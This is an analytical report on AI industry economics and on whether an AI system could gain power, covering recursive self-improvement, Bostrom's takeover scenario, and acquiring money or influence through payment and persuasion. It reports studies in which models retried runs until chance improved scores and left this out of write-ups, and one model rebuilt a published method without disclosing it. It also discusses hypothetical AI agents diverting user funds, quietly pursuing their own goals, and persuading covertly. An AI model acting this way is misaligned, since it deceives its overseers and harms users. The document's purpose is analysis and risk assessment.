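Nvidia kept about 67 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, while Anthropic lost about 3 cents. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than capacity secured for several years. Anthropic had more demand than its existing computing capacity could serve, and it paid a high price to add more quickly.

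AI chips need little tailoring to one company's models, so they resemble Teece's generic assets, which usually give their owner little advantage. But few companies can supply the best AI chips, and several rich AI companies want them. If one buyer refuses Nvidia's price, Nvidia can sell to another. Its profit therefore comes more from scarcity, which may not last, than from a close fit between its chips and a particular model.

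Data centers are scarce because they take time to build. Anthropic's commitments are mostly for computing power and infrastructure, including dedicated capacity that it calls Anthropic Direct and expects to be cheaper. About $70 billion of the total is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If revenue stayed at last quarter's level, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion over a year, slightly less than it owes for these commitments. Reuters had reported in September that Anthropic had at least $518 billion in obligations. About 80 percent of that amount could not be canceled or had to be paid however much capacity Anthropic used.

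Anthropic also depends on other companies to reach customers. Peterson notes that 47 percent of its 2025 revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which took about 16 percent of those sales in fees. The cloud companies also rent computing power to Anthropic, and some invest in it or develop competing models. But the marketplace fees were only 7.6 percent of Anthropic's total revenue, so distribution has cost it much less than computing power.

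### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic is one of several companies selling models, while Nvidia supplies nearly all of those companies, so the difference in their size doesn't measure how the industry divides its profits. The difference in their profit margins is more informative, but several things exaggerate it or make it uncertain.

Anthropic's operating loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic reported a margin of 15 percent with stock-based pay also excluded, down from 19 percent in the previous quarter. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss came from an accounting charge tied to the rising value of its convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The notes rose in value because investors think the company is worth more.

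Companies also record sales differently. Anthropic counts the full price of cloud marketplace sales as revenue and treats the fees as an expense. A company that counted only what it received after fees would report lower revenue for the same business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly figures are unaudited and that its stated commitments exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

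Nvidia's figures raise other questions. *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026) describes how the company has backed loans to AI start-ups that buy its chips, which makes it harder to tell how strong demand would be without that support. In mid-2025 Nvidia also changed how it reported revenue from Singapore. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia's accounting. The focus of the investigation is unclear, and an investigation does not establish that Nvidia did anything wrong.

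Investors had become less confident in Nvidia too. *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that its shares had fallen about 40 percent in a month by November 20, and links the wider market fall to doubts about whether spending on AI will pay off. Nvidia was also going through a management crisis, so the share price is weak evidence about its bargaining power. Nvidia earned far more than Anthropic that quarter, but we don't know how much of those earnings would survive a drop in AI investment.

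### Why competition may push prices toward cost

In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur argue that competition will probably push the price of model access down to the cost of running the models. They expect AI to create an enormous amount of value, but doubt that companies can keep much of it by selling access alone.

Their theoretical argument uses the Bertrand paradox. If two companies sell the same product and customers buy from whichever is cheaper, each company gains by slightly undercutting the other. They keep doing this until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. Neither then earns anything to cover its fixed costs, such as the cost of training a model.

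Narayanan and Kapur think model access fits this theory unusually well. At least three companies offer models of similar quality, and buyers can compare them on hundreds of public benchmarks. The companies' costs are also similar because knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly. Each company can serve customers almost anywhere, whereas a railroad could have a local monopoly. Collusion would be hard because so many slightly weaker models are on sale, and routing software lets customers switch providers easily.

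A company with a better model can charge more than its running costs, but only while its lead lasts. Suppose two companies can each process a million tokens for $2, and customers would pay $1 more for the better model. The company with that model can charge just under $3. If it sells a billion of these million-token units a month, it earns about $1 billion a month above its running costs. That would cover $12 billion of training if the lead lasted a year, but only about $700 million if it lasted three weeks.

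So far, prices have not fallen to the cost of running the models. Anthropic's adjusted margin was positive even though its expenses included developing future models. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Lower prices therefore reduced its revenue growth by about a tenth. Narayanan and Kapur would attribute the high prices partly to a shortage of computing power, which they consider temporary. The research firm SemiAnalysis also thinks the shortage supports high margins, but expects those margins to last.

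### What happened to earlier infrastructure companies

Narayanan and Kapur also studied six industries that required large investments in infrastructure: railroads, electricity, telecommunications, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and commercial aviation. In most of them, the companies that built the infrastructure earned thin profits, and most of the value went to the businesses that used it.

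American railroads earned an estimated 15 percent a year through 1860, when demand exceeded capacity. Capacity then caught up, and many railroads went bankrupt. During the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, network capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices collapsed, and about $2 trillion in stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep only 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as net profit, although many other businesses depend on air travel.

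Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are partial exceptions. Cloud companies made it costly for customers to leave by charging fees for moving data out, signing long contracts and offering services that work only on their own systems. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC gained a near-monopoly in making the most advanced chips.

Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, thinks regulation was the main reason that railroads, electricity companies and telephone companies could not keep more of the value they created. If he is right, lightly regulated AI companies might keep more than the historical comparison suggests. Narayanan and Kapur give this disagreement as one reason for relying on economic theory as well as history.

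They also calculate that higher sales could not make up for thin margins. To recover an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years at a 5 percent net profit margin, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue. The upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP. But the calculation probably overstates the problem, because companies normally subtract depreciation on their equipment when they calculate net profit. A company with a 5 percent net margin would already have covered much of that investment. Thin margins could still disappoint investors who expected high returns.

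### Moving into products and customers' work

Narayanan and Kapur see two ways for AI companies to escape this price competition. One is to gain a near-monopoly, perhaps because a company's models start improving themselves and leave all rivals behind. They consider this highly implausible. The other is to sell more than model access by moving into products and their customers' daily work.

An AI product such as a coding tool is harder to replace than the model inside it because it can accumulate a customer's documents, conversation history and custom procedures. A customer who switched to a rival with an equally good model would have to rebuild all of these. OpenAI has long earned more from ChatGPT than from selling model access directly to software developers, while Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from such sales in early 2026.

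The most ambitious version is a "digital worker" that joins every team in a company. Anthropic launched an early example, Claude Tag, in June 2026. Such a system could become the main store of knowledge about how the company works, and Narayanan and Kapur warn that the company might then be unable to stop using it. This would give an AI company power over its customers even if rivals had better models. Because customers can foresee this, Narayanan and Kapur expect them to resist this kind of product more than any other.

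People's habits can also protect a product. Workers may lose the ability to do a task without AI, or learn skills that apply only to one company's tools. Some users become attached to a model's personality, and their complaints led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. When the quality of work is hard to judge, as in writing, customers may rely on a company's reputation.

OpenAI and Anthropic would face rivals that already have many of these advantages. Microsoft can add AI to the office software that companies already buy, and Google can add it to its own products. Much of the business data that would make an AI product hard to replace is in older systems such as Salesforce and SAP. Charging for results would also be difficult. If an AI company were paid for each customer complaint it resolved, it could close complaints without fixing the problem, and its client could combine several problems into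 one complaint to pay fewer fees.

A partner can also develop the capability itself. The robotics company Figure worked with OpenAI, but in 2025 decided to build its own models because it needed AI that fit its robots closely. Ginkgo Bioworks, by contrast, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose experiments for its automated laboratory and reported a 40 percent cut in the cost of making one protein. Ginkgo sells the resulting product. Peterson found no public information on whether OpenAI receives a share of those sales, so the case is evidence that GPT-5 was useful, but not of how much OpenAI earned from it.

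### How much revenue would justify the valuations

Investors have valued AI companies as if they will keep a great deal of value. Peterson calculated how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion, the prices set in funding rounds in March and May 2026. His method, without two adjustment factors that he sets to 1 in the main case, is:

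value today = sum over years 1 to 10 of (*R*ₜ × *m*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)^*t* + (*R*₁₀ × *m*₁₀ × (1 + *g*)) / ((*r* − *g*) × (1 + *r*)^10)

*R*ₜ is revenue in year *t*, and *m*ₜ is the share of it left as cash after operating costs, taxes and investment. *r* is the discount rate, and *g* is the growth rate after year ten. The first part adds up the cash from the first ten years, and the second gives the value of all later cash.

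Peterson starts from annual sales of $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic. In his main case, the cash margin rises steadily from −10 percent to 25 percent, the discount rate is 15 percent, and cash flow grows by 2 percent a year after year ten. He then changes these assumptions.

| Case | OpenAI's revenue in year ten, $ billion | Anthropic's revenue in year ten, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
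| Main case | 1,321 | 1,469 |
| Margin reaches 40% | 797 | 879 |
| Discount rate of 10% | 571 | 638 |
| Both of these changes | 347 | 386 |
| Losses for five years | 1,440 | 1,634 |
| Value after year ten cut in half | 2,168 | 2,389 |

Together, the two companies would need $2.79 trillion in the main case, or $733 billion with the lower discount rate and higher margin. The range is wide because most of the value lies far in the future. In the main case, OpenAI has $330 billion in cash flow in year ten. Its cash flow after that year would be worth about $2.6 trillion in year ten, or about $640 billion today, which is three quarters of OpenAI's valuation. The valuation therefore depends mostly on whether the company can keep its profits long after it has grown.

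Peterson also asks whether customers could spend that much. If people and businesses spend $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, the two companies would need 56 percent of it in the main case and 15 percent in the optimistic one. Subscriptions alone would not be enough. Even with 200 million consumer subscribers and 100 million business users, up from about 50 million and 9 million in early 2026, OpenAI would earn only about $53 billion a year from them. Most of the rest would have to come from pay-per-use sales, where price competition is strongest.

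Anthropic's valuation had risen to about $1.5 trillion by the time it went public in November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Using that valuation in Peterson's formula, with his other assumptions unchanged, raises the revenue Anthropic needs in year ten to about $2.3 trillion in the main case and about $610 billion in the optimistic case. By comparison, Nvidia's annual revenue would be $463 billion at the rate of its latest quarter.

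The calculation does not show that investors are wrong. They may expect lower risk, or income from advertising, drug royalties or stakes in other businesses. Some investors also sell computing power to these companies, so they can profit even if their shares do badly. The share price in a funding round may also overstate a company's total value, because new investors often receive protections that other shareholders lack.

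### Rapid growth and the purchase of missing assets

Rapid revenue growth is the strongest evidence against the pessimistic view. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. Its revenue would need to grow about 42 percent a year to go from its latest annual pace of $68 billion to $2.3 trillion in ten years, and it grew 47 percent in a single quarter. The optimistic figure requires about 25 percent a year. Few companies have kept up such growth from so large a base, but Anthropic is currently growing much faster than either figure requires.

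Computing capacity seems to have limited this growth as much as demand has. OpenAI reported more than $20 billion in annualized revenue in 2025, when it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity. Peterson estimates that the data centers OpenAI plans to use would raise its capacity to 9.6 gigawatts by the end of 2028. If revenue per gigawatt stayed the same, OpenAI's revenue would reach about $100 billion a year. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since falling prices could reduce revenue per gigawatt.

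AI companies have also raised enough money to buy many assets they lack. Anthropic's IPO brought in more than $81.3 billion, the most any company had initially raised in an IPO. The shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day, even as American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic had already reported $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Together, these sums would cover about a quarter of its stated commitments. It would have to pay the rest from future revenue or new funding, but most inventors in Teece's cases had far less money when they began to acquire assets.

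Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. These engineers help customers adopt its models. EMI was slow to provide similar help when it began selling scanners in the United States, and Anthropic hopes to avoid that problem on a far larger scale.

AI companies can also reduce their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips. Google has used its own AI chips, called TPUs, since 2015, and Amazon designs AI chips too. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was developing one with the chip company Broadcom. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8 percent, so it spends only about 25 cents to produce each dollar's worth of what it sells, and a large buyer with a good design of its own could save a great deal. But the buyer would still need a factory to make the chip, and TSMC has a near-monopoly in advanced manufacturing, so some of Nvidia's bargaining power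 might pass to TSMC instead of to the AI company.

### Models that companies keep for their own use

Revenue from model access also doesn't measure what a company can do with a model it does not sell. Google gave a small group of cybersecurity defenders early access to Gemini 4 Carbon, with no firm date for releasing it to other users. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Narayanan and Kapur cite, predicts that leading companies will let their direct sales of model access decline to protect more profitable products. A company that did this would stop giving rivals and customers full use of its best model.

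Price competition could make it more attractive for a company to use its models for its own projects instead of selling access to them. Suppose a company has enough computing power to earn $10 billion a year by selling access. If running the models costs $4 billion, using all that capacity for its own projects means giving up $6 billion in profit. If competition pushes the price down until the same sales bring in $4.5 billion, it gives up $500 million. The company still has to pay the $4 billion in running costs, so it needs another source of income or investors willing to wait.

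A leading AI company also needs a use for its model that brings a benefit without the assets it lacks. Drugs designed by a model still need clinical trials, and chips still need a manufacturer such as TSMC. AI research needs fewer outside partners because the company already has the staff, data and computers for it, and faster research could extend a three-week lead. The company's accounts would show the cost of the computing time immediately, but would show any benefit only after it started using the new model.

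## Whether one superhuman skill can produce others

Bostrom's takeover scenario starts with a system that excels at AI research and uses that skill to develop the skills it lacks. For this to work, AI research has to speed up even if the other inputs to it grow slowly, and the improvements have to extend to skills other than AI research.

### The AI research loop

Improving AI models is a cycle, because each new model can help build the next. The table shows where this cycle depends on something besides research skill. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses computing power, data and any research tasks that still need people as possible bottlenecks.

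| Step | What it needs besides research skill |
|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | Chips to run the AI researchers |
| Writing the code | Chips to run the AI researchers |
| Running experiments | Chips for test models, and time to wait for results |
| Training the new model | Many chips, suitable data, and possibly months |
| Using the new model as a researcher | Chips to run many copies |

Experiments can use most of an AI company's research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

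Cunningham and colleagues also work out when the cycle would keep accelerating without any additional people or chips. In the simplest version, this happens if:

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

In the formula, software efficiency is higher when a model of a given quality takes less computing power to train. A 1 percent gain in efficiency directly changes the rate of further improvement by *a* percent. It also raises the model's capability by *c* percent, and each extra percent of capability speeds up improvement by *b* percent. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1. If *a* is 0.4, then *b* × *c* must exceed 0.6 for an intelligence explosion. Even full automation of AI research might not meet this condition, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

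*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software gains that let the same chips do more AI research from those that shrink the share of research tasks only people can do. Extra copies of an AI researcher don't give the system a skill it lacked. In the paper's model, they also help less and less while some tasks still need people, because the tasks are complements.

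### The case for a software-driven acceleration

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025, Forethought) argues that AI progress could accelerate even if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Once AI can do all of AI research, a company could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. They would improve the software, which would let the same chips run more or better researchers. The main thing slowing this process is that researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find.

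Eth and Davidson summarize the balance with a number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If the amount of AI research grows in proportion to software quality, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 1.4, the next two take 4.9 and 4.0 months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into 33 months. If *r* is 0.8 instead, they take 7.1 and 8.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

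The central estimate of *r* is 1.4 for image recognition, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for the amount of data that systems need when learning by trial and error. Eth and Davidson think such figures leave out some gains, such as better ways of using a model after training, and put *r* for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They expect *r* to fall to zero eventually, as software approaches physical limits.

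An *r* above 1 would also make a short lead matter more. Suppose a company is three weeks ahead of a rival that follows the same path. With a doubling time of six months, its software is about 8 percent better than the rival's. Once the doubling time has fallen to three weeks, the same lead makes its software twice as good.

Training time is a separate obstacle. More efficient software could make training runs shorter, but a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner cannot also use all of it to train a better model.

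### How far research effort can replace computing power

These estimates of *r* come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so they may attribute to researchers some progress that came from extra chips. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. If chips stayed fixed and the elasticity of substitution between computing and research effort were 1, *r* would be only a third as large. The estimate of 1.4 would fall to about 0.5, and Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 would fall to 0.3 to 1.3.

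Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that would suggest one can easily replace the other. Using this method, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which is high enough for AI researchers to make up for a fixed supply of chips.

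They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, rather than just computing in general. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra research effort is useless without more experiments. The two estimates differ because the largest models grew so quickly that near-full-size experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages, while each unit of computing got cheaper.

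The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, so they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of OpenAI's spending which implies that research computing was nine times training computing, although the two figures may count different things. The higher estimate is also uncertain, because it dropped to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way.

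Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) approaches the question from the other end, by asking how much faster AI software could improve if today's chips had unlimited research talent behind them. Each elasticity implies a maximum, if both inputs start out equally important:

| Elasticity | Maximum speedup of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
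| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Estimates from other parts of the economy mostly imply a maximum below about 100, and some imply 2. The Forethought note considers a maximum below 10 implausible, because unlimited talent could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. The note adds that the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, apparently without slowing progress in algorithms. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but a weaker one against 0.5.

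But small experiments may be a poor guide to large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore bring little benefit until a company has enough chips to use them in large models.

The Forethought note gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing within a year. The range is wide because there are few measurements. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, which would test the disputed assumption directly.

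### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the best Claude model of February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9 percent per point if spread evenly over the 16 points.

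The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it relies on people's impressions of their own productivity. But the gain per point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19 percent a point, above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so 2025 may already be a poor guide.

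### Tests of AI doing AI research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Neither had seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

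Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. A company that used such a model for research would need people to check every result.

Newer models did better, but the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye note that this suggests AI still has difficulty carrying out known ideas, as well as thinking of new ones.

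In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less clearly defined task. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and allowed six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time for each paper. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

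The agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and when AI reviewers criticized the work, they mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, except that it spent the money too fast. According to R&D World, the money ran out in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours that the agent could not use.

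The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and there were only two papers. Blind review has problems too. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a paper by a system called The AI Scientist passed the first round of review at a conference workshop, but the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues add that the system's developers submitted three papers and only one scored high enough.

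AI does better when a computer can score each attempt. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 far outperformed the other models, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. In a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule.

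Shallower improvements can run out. In *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) contrast a new optimization method from human researchers, which cut a model's training time by 21 percent, with AI-written chip code that ran over 15 percent better than the best human versions. An expert said the AI's strategy resembled the best human ones but was "executed better". Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

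AI companies have also let models do parts of real projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol handled the later stage of Luna's training with fairly loose instructions. But the independent evaluator METR (2026) did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research. According to FutureSearch, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had also not reached Google's own thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research.

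These results may soon be out of date. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that the tasks a leading model could complete half the time grew from ones that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds in 2022 to ones that would take about 12 hours in early 2026. Neither Epoch AI nor Kirgis and colleagues tested the leading models of November 2026.

### What existing superiority has spread to

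Computers have been better than people at chess for decades, but that skill has not produced others. Playing chess well does not help an engine learn anything else. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but its developers had to apply it to each game and train a separate network for each one.

The models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 have skills well beyond mathematics. OpenAI announced in October that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). By July, a user of Anthropic's Fable had obtained a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Terence Tao discusses it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Models from both companies are also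 among the best at coding and office work.

The models' developers trained them on text, code and problems from many fields, so several skills improved together. This does not show that the models used mathematics to learn the other skills. Training a chess engine does not improve other skills in this way. For one skill to produce another, a system would have to use the first to create the second, for example by inventing a training method that gives the next model an ability the first one lacked.

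Early cases of models improving AI fall short of one superhuman skill producing others. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent but did not add a new skill. Sol's work on Luna comes closer, because one model shaped what another could do. But Luna is the smaller model, so it probably did not learn much that Sol could not already do.

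Skill in mathematics also does not guarantee skill in AI research. Fable helped settle the famous Jacobian conjecture, yet Fable 5 made no progress in Epoch AI's test. One likely reason is that mathematical answers can be much easier to check. Tao noted that anyone could verify the counterexample extremely quickly, whereas testing a training method takes many hours of chip time and gives noisy results.

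Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research and similar checkable tasks, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities are enough to keep the loop going. A company's models could improve rapidly at mathematics, coding and making software more efficient, but slowly at negotiation or running a business, where good data are scarce and success takes longer to judge. The gains might still spread to broad capabilities if a narrow system found, for instance, a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples. Bostrom's route from one skill to many depends heavily on a discovery of that kind.

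Success in mathematics also didn't give the models control over money, hardware or people. OpenAI supplied the chips and decided when to publish. Anyone can copy a published proof, just as anyone can copy the simplex algorithm, so a proof can bring its discoverer a reputation but little bargaining power. A better AI model is a more useful source of power because a company can keep it secret, but the company also controls the chips the model needs to run.

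## Obtaining other people's assets by payment, persuasion or intrusion

Most of the assets an AI system lacks already belong to somebody. The system, or the people who control it, can pay the owners, persuade them to help, or break into their computers.

### Payment

A seller wants a payment that will clear and a customer it can sue. Only legal persons can hold bank accounts or be sued. These are the people and organizations, such as companies, that the law allows to own property, sign contracts and go to court. An AI system can find a supplier, negotiate a price and write the order, but it is not a legal person, so a person or organization has to provide the money and sign the contract.

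Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month that year. The model looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers. It could also pay staff of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, by the hour to restock the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time asked people to send payments to an account that did not exist. In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly avoided losses. Even if a model had run the shop perfectly, it would have been trading with other people's money and would have had no claim to the profit.

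Many people now let AI agents spend money for them. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), these agents can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse. An agent that diverted one dollar from each of 10 million users would collect $10 million, but every one of those users would have an unfamiliar charge on their statement.

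If owners keep the proceeds of their AI systems' work, as Grace thinks plausible, the systems cannot build up wealth by reinvesting. A system that started with $1,000, earned 5 percent a month and reinvested all its profit would have about $18,700 after five years. An equally skilled system whose owner withdrew the profit each month would still have $1,000, and the owner would have collected $3,000.

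Grace also describes how an unpaid system could gain a little influence. A system that writes advertisements for its owner might write ones that sell the product but also slightly further a goal of its own, and the owner might never notice.

Grace thinks AI systems have another serious disadvantage as employees, because people do not understand them well enough to predict their behavior. Suppose an AI system would save an employer $20,000 a year but might cause a loss of $2 million. The expected saving disappears if the yearly chance of that loss reaches 1 percent. An employer who cannot tell whether the chance is 0.1 percent or 5 percent may prefer to hire a person, so the system also needs the employer's trust, a complementary asset it cannot simply buy.

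In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They argue that a system with something to lose, and a lawful way to gain more, has less reason to fight people for control. But the same rights would remove the barrier that Grace describes. The risk depends largely on how rich a system could become before anyone discovered that its goals were harmful.

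In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", an idea the Commission did not adopt. Critics feared that manufacturers would use the new status to avoid liability for their products. According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

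A system might not need a change in the law if it can find a person to sign on its behalf, either knowingly or believing that the orders come from a human manager. It would then depend on that person's honesty, because it could not sue them for keeping the money.

These obstacles apply to an AI system acting for itself. Its owner can already sign contracts and spend the system's earnings on anything for sale, as Anthropic does with computing power. The owner's payment fails mainly when the asset is scarce, the seller prefers another customer, or nobody is allowed to sell it, as with a regulator's approval.

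### Debaters, canvassers and AI models

Persuasion could bring in assets that are not for sale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral.

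| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, points | AI's lead over them, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI models were also better at winning over opponents. Among people who started out against the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI model ended up in favor, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

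Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Limiting the AI to human length and speed had a much larger effect than the coaching, and the AI then did no better than the coached debaters.

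The AI's lead therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. This advantage is real, but it works only on people willing to read long messages.

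In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. At the AI's rate, raising an extra £1 million would take about 4.7 million conversations. The £1 limit makes this a poor guide to what the AI could get from a rich donor, but the bonus was also a windfall, which people may give away more easily than their own savings.

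### Covert persuasion and the problem of attention

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary chatbot use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The open conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the eight weeks of covert argument.

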